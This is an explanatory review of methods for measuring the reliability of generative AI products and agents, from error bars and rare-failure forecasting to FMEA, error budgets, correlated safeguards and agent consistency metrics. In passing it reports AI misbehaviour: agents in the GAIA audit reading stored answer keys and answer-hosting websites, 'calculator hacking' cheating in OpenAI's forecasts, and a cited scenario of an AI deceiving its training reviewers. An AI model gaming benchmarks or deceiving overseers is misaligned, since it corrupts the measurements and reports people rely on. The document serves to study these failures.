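*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this kind of statistics to benchmark scores, treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. The usual 95% interval for a failure rate p measured on n questions is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and Miller widens it when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage. These error bars suit ordinary benchmark scores, but the usual formula is unreliable when failures are very rare. After 119 tests with no failures,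 it gives 0 ± 0, whereas the exact upper bound is 2.5%.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) took a Bayesian approach in *HiBayES*. Their model sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as data-science problems in Python. Subdomains in the same domain inform each other's estimates, which statisticians call partial pooling. If the domain's average success rate is μ, and the model gives that average the weight of ν observations, a subdomain with C correct answers out of N has an estimated success rate of

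(C + μν) / (N + ν).

If a domain average of 80% is given the weight of 40 observations, a subdomain with 9 correct answers out of 10 gets an estimate of 82%, close to the domain average. A subdomain with 900 correct answers out of 1,000 gets 89.6%, close to its own observed rate of 90%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call their own model HIP-LLM. It pools in the same way, but it adds weights for how often users bring each kind of task. It also replaces the single prior with a range of priors. If the assessor will say only that the domain average is between 70% and 90%, the first subdomain's estimate becomes a range from 74% to 90%, and the second's a range from 89.2% to 90%. The width of each range shows how much the conclusion depends on the assessor's opinion. Their comparison of the three methods comes down to this:

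| | Miller | HiBayES | HIP-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks | wider error bars | partial pooling | partial pooling |
| Mix of tasks in use | taken from the benchmark | taken from the benchmark | stated explicitly |
| Prior beliefs | none | one uninformative prior | a range of priors |
| Result | interval for the failure rate | distribution of the failure rate | range of distributions, also for a run of future tasks |

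HIP-LLM's experiments don't show that it is more accurate than simpler methods. In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6% and 100 to 1,000 tests per subdomain, its central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% when it had the correct task mix. HiBayES gave 57.5%, and a basic model without pooling gave 57.8%. All three methods' 90% intervals contained the true value. With roughly ten times as much data, the methods nearly agreed, but two of HIP-LLM's central estimates lay outside their own 90% intervals, which must be a mistake.

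The results for real models are also inconsistent. The paper ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and GPT-4o second, and gives all four models roughly an 80% to 87% chance of getting the next task right. But weighting the paper's accuracy scores by its own task weights gives GPT-4o about 68%, the lowest of the four. The ranking is therefore not safe to use, though the mathematics of the method doesn't depend on it.

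### Agents with memory

HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent once their failure rates are fixed, which is plausible when each task starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say HIP-LLM shouldn't be used for long conversations or for agents, whose earlier actions affect later ones.

An agent that deletes the wrong file in its second step may fail at every later step. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of its steps on average and each job has ten steps. If the failures are independent, about 60% of jobs finish without a failure. If instead one job in 20 goes wrong from the start and fails at every step, 95% of jobs finish without a failure. The failure rate per step is the same in both cases, so a customer can't work out from it how often a whole job will succeed.

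Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to test the effect of memory. They asked a model 300 reading questions in one continuous session and measured how much text built up. Then they raised the assumed accuracy on those questions from 91.5% to 94% and 94.5%, and found that HIP-LLM's estimates rose smoothly. This shows what happens when memory changes the average success rate, but not when failures cluster, which is the more serious problem for agents. They suggest models in which a session moves between hidden states, each with its own failure rate, and Zhao cites a 2026 follow-up of this kind.

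### Testing where failures are likely

When failures are rare, most random tests pass and add little information. With *importance sampling*, a tester runs failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then weights the results to correct for this. If P(x) is the frequency of case x in use and Q(x) is its frequency in the test, each failure on x counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure. In the toy example from the first section, mid-month plan changes made up 3% of households' questions and always failed. If 500 of 1,000 test questions are about these changes, each failure has a weight of 0.03/0.5 = 0.06, and the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.06 / 1,000, or 3%.

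Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to test school maths problems whose names and numbers can be changed. "Five nines" means 99.999% success. They calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% would take ten million random runs, compared with the 300,000 needed to show that the rate is below that level.

Failures were very concentrated. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By learning which values caused failures, the method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. On another problem, it needed 4 to 16 times fewer. It also distinguished between two models that both scored above 99.9%, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

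The reduction in testing would probably be smaller for a billing assistant. The maths problems had a fixed list of values to vary, which a customer's complaint lacks. Customers also usually see only one answer, but Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when most of several answers to the same problem were wrong, which made failures more concentrated.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They drew answers from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then reweighted them to estimate how often the original would do so. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original repeatedly. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial products, and the estimates depend on an AI judge. The failure rate also depended heavily on how the request was worded. For one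 request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised it to 19%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's replies and approaches a rare failure through milder ones. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. Each stage of the search starts from the prompts that reached the previous stage, so the method can reach rare behavior with as few as 200 tests.

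Eshra and colleagues estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. But their prompts are artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and using a different model's vocabulary changes the results, so they say their figures don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

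Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each test request they estimate p, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behavior. A request can have a p of 1 in 10,000 without anyone ever seeing it fail. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

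log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of requests that score above ψ. Extending the line to n = 1,000,000 gives a forecast for the riskiest request in a million. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few patterns.

The researchers tested this on models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000.

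The average error was much worse, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, so its errors were more often on the cautious side.

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and they assumed that the mix of requests stays the same. For most of the misuse forecasts, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the chance of any harmful answer, and they report accurate forecasts for new requests. Their test was fairly easy, though. They split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so the "new" requests were mostly rewordings of ones in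 the test set, and there were only about twice as many new requests as test-set requests.

Two other papers build on the same work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates for individual rare events, which could replace the rough figures used in the forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the agent so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of its worst case on a large set.

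OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often a model would misbehave with the rates measured after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. To make the forecasts, an AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in those replies. It counted them again in real conversations after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate.

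For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. This gives some support for using an earlier version's record as prior evidence, at least for known failures and similar models.

The worst forecast was for a type of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the later figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might reduce. They also tried to detect any new misbehavior occurring in more than about 0.003% of replies. By the 3/p rule, a company needs about 100,000 independent replies with no cases to rule out a rate that high.

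The same grader produced both the forecasts and the later figures, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is the true rate. If the grader wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 good replies, false alarms would make up more than half of the forecast for calculator hacking.

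## Which reliability engineering methods carry over to generative AI?

Besides measuring how often a product fails, engineers have to find the causes, fix them and check that the fixes worked. They have established methods for this, many developed for machinery. Pan and colleagues review the main ones and conclude that they still apply to AI if engineers reinterpret a few terms. A stress may be a misleading document instead of heat, a repair may be a change to the product's instructions, and exposure may be a number of tool calls instead of miles. The methods that depend on parts wearing out at random are the hardest to carry over.

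### Random and systematic failures

A pressure valve can fail because a spring corrodes, which is an example of a *random hardware failure*. Two valves of the same design will usually fail at different times, so engineers can measure an average failure rate, install a spare and replace whichever valve breaks.

A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in the design or in how people make or use the product. ISO/IEC's 2023 technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* says that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can remove such a failure. A second copy of a faulty program can't serve as a backup, because it fails on the same inputs.

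For an engineer deciding what to do, a generative model's failures are systematic, even though its answers vary and nobody can predict each failure. The chance of a wrong answer depends on the model's weights, its instructions and the documents it reads, so an identical copy has the same chance. If the billing assistant gets mid-month plan changes wrong 30% of the time, replacing it with an identical copy changes nothing, while rewriting its instructions might.

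### Failure mode and effects analysis

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list what each part of a product should do, how it could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. They then look for ways to detect or prevent those failures. Pan and colleagues' AI version adds failures in areas such as memory, tool permissions and handoffs between AI agents.

Wrong refund information is a real problem. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which an airline's chatbot had given inaccurate information about bereavement fares. For the billing assistant, an entry for an invented refund policy might look like this:

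| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Answer refund questions from the current policy |
| Failure mode | Promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow |
| Possible causes | The search finds no relevant passage and the model fills the gap; the search finds last year's policy |
| Effect | The customer relies on the promise, and the company must pay or break it |
| Severity | Class 3 (materially wrong billing guidance) |
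| Warning signs | The answer cites no passage, or contradicts the one it cites |
| Controls | Require a supporting passage; remove expired policies from the search; transfer the customer if the search finds nothing |

Listing the causes separately is useful because they need different controls. Requiring a supporting passage helps when the search finds nothing, but not when it finds last year's policy, because the assistant can quote that policy accurately and still be wrong.

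Some engineers also rank the failures by criticality, which usually combines severity and probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates this with an AI system that deceives its human reviewers during training. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the probability as "low but non-zero", and concludes that the extreme score justifies more work on measuring the risk. But almost any imaginable catastrophe would get the same rating, so such a ranking mostly reflects severity. The company can estimate the probability of invented refunds better because it can count them.

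Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI because it targets defects in individual components, assumes that they fail at random, and misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole. This is a strong objection to giving a model a failure rate as if it were a valve. It is weaker against the refund entry, which contains no failure rate and covers the documents as well as the model. ISO/IEC's technical report also includes a version of FMEA for the process of training a model.

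FMEA depends on people anticipating failures and having access to the product's parts. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) instead worked backwards from public incident reports, partly because its researchers couldn't examine the systems' components.

### Accelerated testing

Accelerated testing makes hardware fail sooner. If engineers know that a certain temperature ages a part 20 times as fast as normal, 500 hours in an oven at that temperature represent 10,000 hours of use. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do something similar with AI: run more tasks in less time, use more difficult or hostile inputs, or worsen the operating conditions, for example by making a tool time out.

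Running more tasks carries over well. The billing assistant handles 144,000 conversations in a 30-day month, and a company with enough computing power could simulate that many in a day. The simulation would miss only failures that depend on the passage of time, such as a policy document going out of date.

Harder inputs are a bigger problem because they usually have no equivalent of the factor of 20. One of Pan and colleagues' cases is a study by Faddi and colleagues, who attacked an image classifier by altering its images and counted its errors as they retrained it. Those counts show how well the classifier withstands attacks of a given strength, but they don't give an error rate for ordinary photos, because nobody knows how many ordinary photos one altered photo represents.

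A company can use a stress test to estimate a failure rate if it also measures how often the stress occurs in use. Suppose the account database times out in 2% of real conversations, and the assistant fails in 40% of tests that simulate a timeout. Timeouts then add 0.8 percentage points to the assistant's overall failure rate.

Stress tests can also show whether the safeguards work. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of an AI agent system in production, describes deliberately breaking the system's rules to see whether its automatic checks would detect the violations. The reason was an earlier discovery that 67 checks had been running on empty text for months, with nothing to distinguish them from checks that worked.

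### Failure reporting and corrective action

In a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system*, or FRACAS, staff record each failure, find its cause, change something, and check that the failure has become rarer. Pan and colleagues want each record to include the product's exact configuration, its amount of use, the severity of the failure, and the steps that led to it.

AI companies already use some of these methods. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) highlights Anthropic's admission that its evaluations had not captured the degradation. Anthropic's privacy practices, which protect users' conversations, also made the investigation harder.

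The company's coding agent, Claude Code, had a similar problem the following spring. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three unrelated product changes in March and April. Each affected a different share of traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. The changes were in the product, not the API, so testing the model through the API would not have found them.

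Confirming a fix takes more work with a generative product, because one right answer is weak evidence. For mid-month plan changes, the company needs nine right answers in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is now below the old 30%, and 99 in a row to be equally confident that it is below 3%. The company should also vary the question's wording, because the fix may work only for the version it tests.

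### Reliability growth and the self-driving cars

As engineers find and fix faults, failures should become less frequent. Engineers use *reliability growth models* to fit a curve to failure data, so they can check whether reliability is improving and sometimes predict how long it will take to reach a target. For generative AI, retraining the AI model or tightening its permissions counts as a fix.

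Pan and colleagues demonstrate the idea with data on self-driving cars that four companies tested on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The failure they count is a *disengagement*, which means that the car left autonomous mode. It isn't a crash, and the count misses dangerous driving if nobody took over. For each company, they model the expected number of disengagements in month t as

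miles driven × e^(α + βt).

Here α sets the starting rate per mile and β is the trend. A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | β | Standard error | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
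| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

Ranking companies by their number of disengagements is badly misleading without accounting for mileage. Waymo had the most disengagements, about four times as many as Zoox, but it drove so much further that its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's.

The standard errors matter just as much. If disengagements occur independently, the variance of a monthly count equals its expected value. This assumption gives Waymo's slope a standard error of 0.011, so the slope is 1.9 standard errors below zero and looks like a weak improvement. But Waymo's counts varied about twice as much as the assumption allows, perhaps because its routes or its fleet changed. Pan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the standard error by the square root of the extra variation:

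0.011 × √2.03 ≈ 0.016.

After the correction, the slope of Waymo's apparent trend is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%, so Waymo may well have been improving, but these data aren't enough to establish it. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring and not report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain.

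The same correction could easily change a decision about the billing assistant. Suppose serious failures fall from 80 one week to 55 the next after a fix, with the same number of conversations each week. If the failures are independent, the drop is 2.2 standard errors, and most analysts would call it real. If the variance of the weekly counts is twice what independence implies, the drop is only 1.5 standard errors.

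Growth models also have problems that the car data don't show. An update that fixes refund questions can make late-fee questions worse, and the failure rate can fall because customers have started asking easier questions. Pan and colleagues suggest including the model version and document collection in the analysis, which helps only if the company doesn't change everything at once. They also say that such an analysis of AI agents would need long-term field records that include amounts of use, and that nobody has assembled these yet.

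### Service-level objectives and error budgets

Companies that run large web services set *service-level objectives*, which Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines as target levels for a service's reliability. The *error budget* is the number of failures the target allows. If the objective is for 99% of the billing assistant's conversations to end without a serious failure, the budget is 1% of its 144,000 monthly conversations, or 1,440 failures a month. While budget remains, the team can keep releasing changes. When it runs out, the team stops releasing changes and works on reliability.

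In *Service Levels and Error Budgets*, Jones and Murphy argue that 100% reliability is almost never the right target, and describe how Google uses its error budget to release features as quickly as it can. Error budgets suit generative products, which nobody expects to be perfect. *The CASE Framework* (2026) extends them to AI agents by reducing an agent's autonomy as the budget runs down. The company might start by letting an agent settle small disputes alone, then require staff to approve more of its decisions as failures accumulate.

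Counting the failures is the difficult part. A failed web request usually leaves an error code in a log, but a wrong answer doesn't. If an AI judge wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, its false alarms alone will use up the budget of 1,440. Khlaaf doubts that engineers can quantify new kinds of AI failure the way they quantify failures in web operations. This doubt seems too pessimistic about wrong late fees, which experts can check, but right about failures nobody has defined yet.

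A budget also has to account for the severity of failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes counting a critical failure as 3 points, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5, and limits customer-facing products to 5 points per 1,000 requests. If each conversation is one request, the billing assistant gets 720 points a month. That would permit 240 critical failures, each counting the same as six low-severity ones. A separate, much smaller budget for critical failures would prevent this.

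### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers often add a second safeguard to catch what the first one misses. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 1% of requests, and its filter misses 5% of harmful answers. If the two failures are independent, a harmful answer gets through on 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of requests.

If they are correlated, the rate is higher. Write a for the model's failure rate, b for the filter's miss rate and ρ for the correlation between the two failures across demands. The probability that both fail is

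ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

With a correlation of 0.3, the model and the filter fail together at a rate of 0.0005 + 0.3 × 0.0217, or about 0.7%. That is 14 times the rate if their failures were independent, and the filter stops only about 30% of the model's failures. At a correlation of 0.44, the highest possible with these two failure rates, the filter stops none of them.

The company can avoid the problem by measuring the filter's miss rate on the model's own failures instead of on some other collection of harmful text. If the filter misses 5% of those failures, multiplying the two rates gives the correct figure of 0.05% without assuming independence.

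Experiments suggest that the correlation can be very high when both parts use the same model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which either failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.92. Bad handoffs could explain part of this, since the second agent depends on the first. But the association weakened significantly when the second agent used a different model, so sharing a model must explain some of it. Using a model from a different vendor did not weaken the association significantly further.

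Correlation has the opposite effect on a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each of four steps works 75% of the time, the chain's success rate can range from 0%, if the failures never overlap, to 75%, if they always coincide. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow this range by measuring how often the steps fail together. In one four-step test, adding more of these measurements raised the success rate they could guarantee from about 25% to 41%.

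Even large groups of different models share failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, so even a company that measures those correlations could underestimate how often all its models fail together. Seventeen problems is a small number, though, and an error in the answer key would look like a failure by all 67 models.

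In practice, a vote can do worse than that limit, and even worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

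Some of that agreement comes from the test format. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement depends on how many answers are possible and how tempting the wrong ones are. A customer's question has no fixed list of answers, so two models may be less likely to invent the same refund policy. They could still both accept an invented policy as plausible, which is the more serious danger when one model checks another.

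### Safety integrity levels for learned models

Khlaaf's main argument concerns safety integrity levels, which set targets for dangerous failures. Software qualifies for a level mainly through what Khlaaf calls "Production Excellence", in which developers use more rigorous techniques at higher levels, including mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification.

Khlaaf argues that many of these techniques don't transfer to learned models, and that better ones wouldn't be enough. The existing techniques assume that a program's design determines its behavior, but a learned model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. A company could therefore write flawless training code and still have little evidence about what its assistant will tell a customer. Khlaaf recommends assessing risks separately for each intended use, much as aviation authorities certify each aircraft design.

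This is a persuasive criticism of carrying a software level over to a model. Testing could fill some of the gap. About 300 tests without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100 demands, the highest failure rate that SIL 2 allows for a function that rarely has to act. But the tests would have to resemble real emergencies, and they wouldn't replace the development evidence that the standard expects.

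ISO/IEC's January 2024 technical report extends the existing measures against systematic failures to AI, and sorts uses of AI by how much they affect safety. These range from AI that makes automated decisions inside a safety function to AI that is so well separated from the function that it can't affect it. Engineers can therefore sometimes avoid needing a safety level for the model by putting a conventional safeguard around it. For example, ordinary code could block any refund above $50, whatever the assistant decides. This works for actions with a clear limit, but it doesn't stop the assistant from inventing a policy, because no simple rule can detect an invented policy.

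The car industry concedes more to Khlaaf. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) accepts that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers instead write an *assurance argument* for their own project, explaining why the AI parts are safe enough and giving the supporting evidence. This is more honest than using a checklist that doesn't fit, but it relies much more on the reviewer's judgement.

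The older car standards still apply alongside it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and systematic faults, while ISO 21448 covers cases where nothing has broken but a function isn't good enough for its task. An invented refund policy resembles the cases in ISO 21448, although neither standard covers billing assistants.

According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, the first part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 will set more detailed requirements for functional safety and AI, for use with existing safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples, and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. The engineers at Alstom treat the 2024 technical report as interim guidance. Lefebvre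 Renard and colleagues say that the railway industry currently uses AI only where safety doesn't depend on it.

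## How is an AI agent's reliability measured apart from its accuracy?

An AI agent works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a booking system. Benchmarks for agents usually report accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed. An agent with 90% accuracy might fail at random, with a 90% chance of success on every task, or it might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the rest.

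Repeating each task separates these cases. *Pass^k* is the chance that the agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, and *pass@k* is the chance that it succeeds on at least one. If p is the agent's chance of success on a given task and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = average of p^k over all tasks,

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all tasks.

With eight attempts per task, the results are very different:

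| Agent | One attempt | All eight | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at random, 10% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% | over 99.99% |
| Always fails on the same 10% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works, while pass^k suits customer service, where eight customers may ask the same thing and the agent gets one attempt at each request.

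The probability of failure on demand is 10% for both agents. A customer who brings eight different tasks, drawn at random, has a 43% chance of eight successes with either agent. Pass^k therefore adds information about how failures are distributed across tasks, not about how many there are. This is useful to the company because staff can find and take over the tasks on which an agent always fails, but they can't do this if it fails at random. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which a group of researchers sent to the US standards agency, makes this argument for running every test task several times. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) likewise treats variation between runs as a signal rather than noise.

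### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The Princeton group has also built a much fuller measure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) surveyed aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and found four concerns common to all of them. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
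|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance; harm severity |

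*Outcome consistency* is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on a given task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

Two metrics compare the agent's steps from run to run. One looks at how often the agent used each type of action. The other counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of actions into another and divides by the length of the longer one. If an agent searches, opens a page and answers in one run, but searches twice before opening the page in the next, the sequences differ by one step in four, so the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Resource consistency is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of resource use, such as cost or time, divided by its mean. If v is 0.3, the score is about 0.74.

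Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 20% to 18%.

For predictability, the agent rates its own confidence after each task. Calibration compares the stated confidence with the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The *Brier score* combines the two. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

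1 − average of (c − y)².

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

The overall score averages three of the four dimensions:

R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

Consistency is the average of three components: outcome, steps and resources. The two step metrics together count as one component. Predictability is the Brier score alone, and robustness is the average of its three metrics. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the agent 0.839 for consistency, 0.844 for predictability and 0.973 for robustness, which average to an overall score of 0.89.

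That 0.89 is not a probability, and it doesn't mean that 89% of anything succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues say they aren't measuring reliability in the classical sense. They argue that the classical definition doesn't transfer directly to agents because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which demands an agent will meet, or under what conditions it will work. They offer their metrics as a substitute until someone does. This is reasonable for an agent that browses the web for anybody, but less convincing for one that handles airline bookings, since Zhao's billing assistant shows how a company could define all three.

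### Why consistent failure scores well

The paper's first preprint calculated outcome consistency incorrectly. The formula divided a task's sample variance, which has K − 1 in its denominator when there are K runs, by p̂(1 − p̂), which is the variance with K in the denominator. Whenever the runs disagreed, the ratio was above 1 and the score was negative, so the software set it to 0. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored 0, the same as one with a near-even split. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, explains the correction. Outcome-consistency figures from the early preprint are too low and shouldn't be reused.

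The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. If an agent's true chance of success on a task is p, its average score over K runs is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

A task that an agent completes half the time should score 0 for consistency. On average it scores 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three, because the results of a few runs often agree by chance. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

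A task on which the agent always fails gets a perfect score, since p̂ = 0 gives (−1)² = 1. Rabanser and colleagues intend this because they want a measure that doesn't repeat accuracy. They consider an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks much easier to manage than one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task.

As a diagnosis, that is sound. It becomes a defect when the figure goes into an overall score called reliability, because a product that never performs its service isn't reliable in any ordinary sense. An agent that declined every task and reported zero confidence would get 1 for outcome consistency and 1 for predictability. (Its robustness would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.)

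A less accurate agent can be more consistent. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a test of general assistants, the least accurate agent is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. It gets 12.9% of the questions right and scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, while GPT-5.5 gets 62.8% right and scores 0.60.

The metric can also fall when an agent improves. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score drops from 1 towards 0, and it recovers only as the agent approaches success every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Consistent failure is a simpler explanation for part of this, and they offer it for some of the hardest GAIA questions. Reporting how many tasks an agent always, sometimes and never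 completes would distinguish consistent success from consistent failure.

### How the experiment worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used all 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, apart from formatting.

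The other test was the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The original version has 50 tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of them, so the researchers kept only the other 26. Some answer keys, for example, require cancelling flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned version.

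Faulty tasks distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy as 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the clean ones. Its predictability rises from 0.56 to 0.78, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing faulty tasks can lower consistency, because every agent gets a perfect consistency score on a task that none can pass.

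The researchers ran each task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They admit that this may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. They used GPT-4o to reword each task five ways in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats and injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls.

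The fault test makes 20% of calls fail, but in the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding, so all three fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, and only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. Most agents score close to 1 for fault robustness, which may mean only that they encountered few faults.

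GAIA had more serious problems. The researchers' audit found that the software running the agents stored the correct answers in a directory the agents could read. Its file paths also included the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The final version of the paper fixes the first two problems and blocks the common sites, so its GAIA results are more trustworthy than the preprint's.

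The number of runs per task is also uncertain. The paper reports five, but the dashboard's τ-bench figures fit three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three attempts at each of 26 tasks. Five attempts per task would make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. The model's outcome consistency of 0.829 also fits three runs exactly, if five of the 26 tasks had mixed results.

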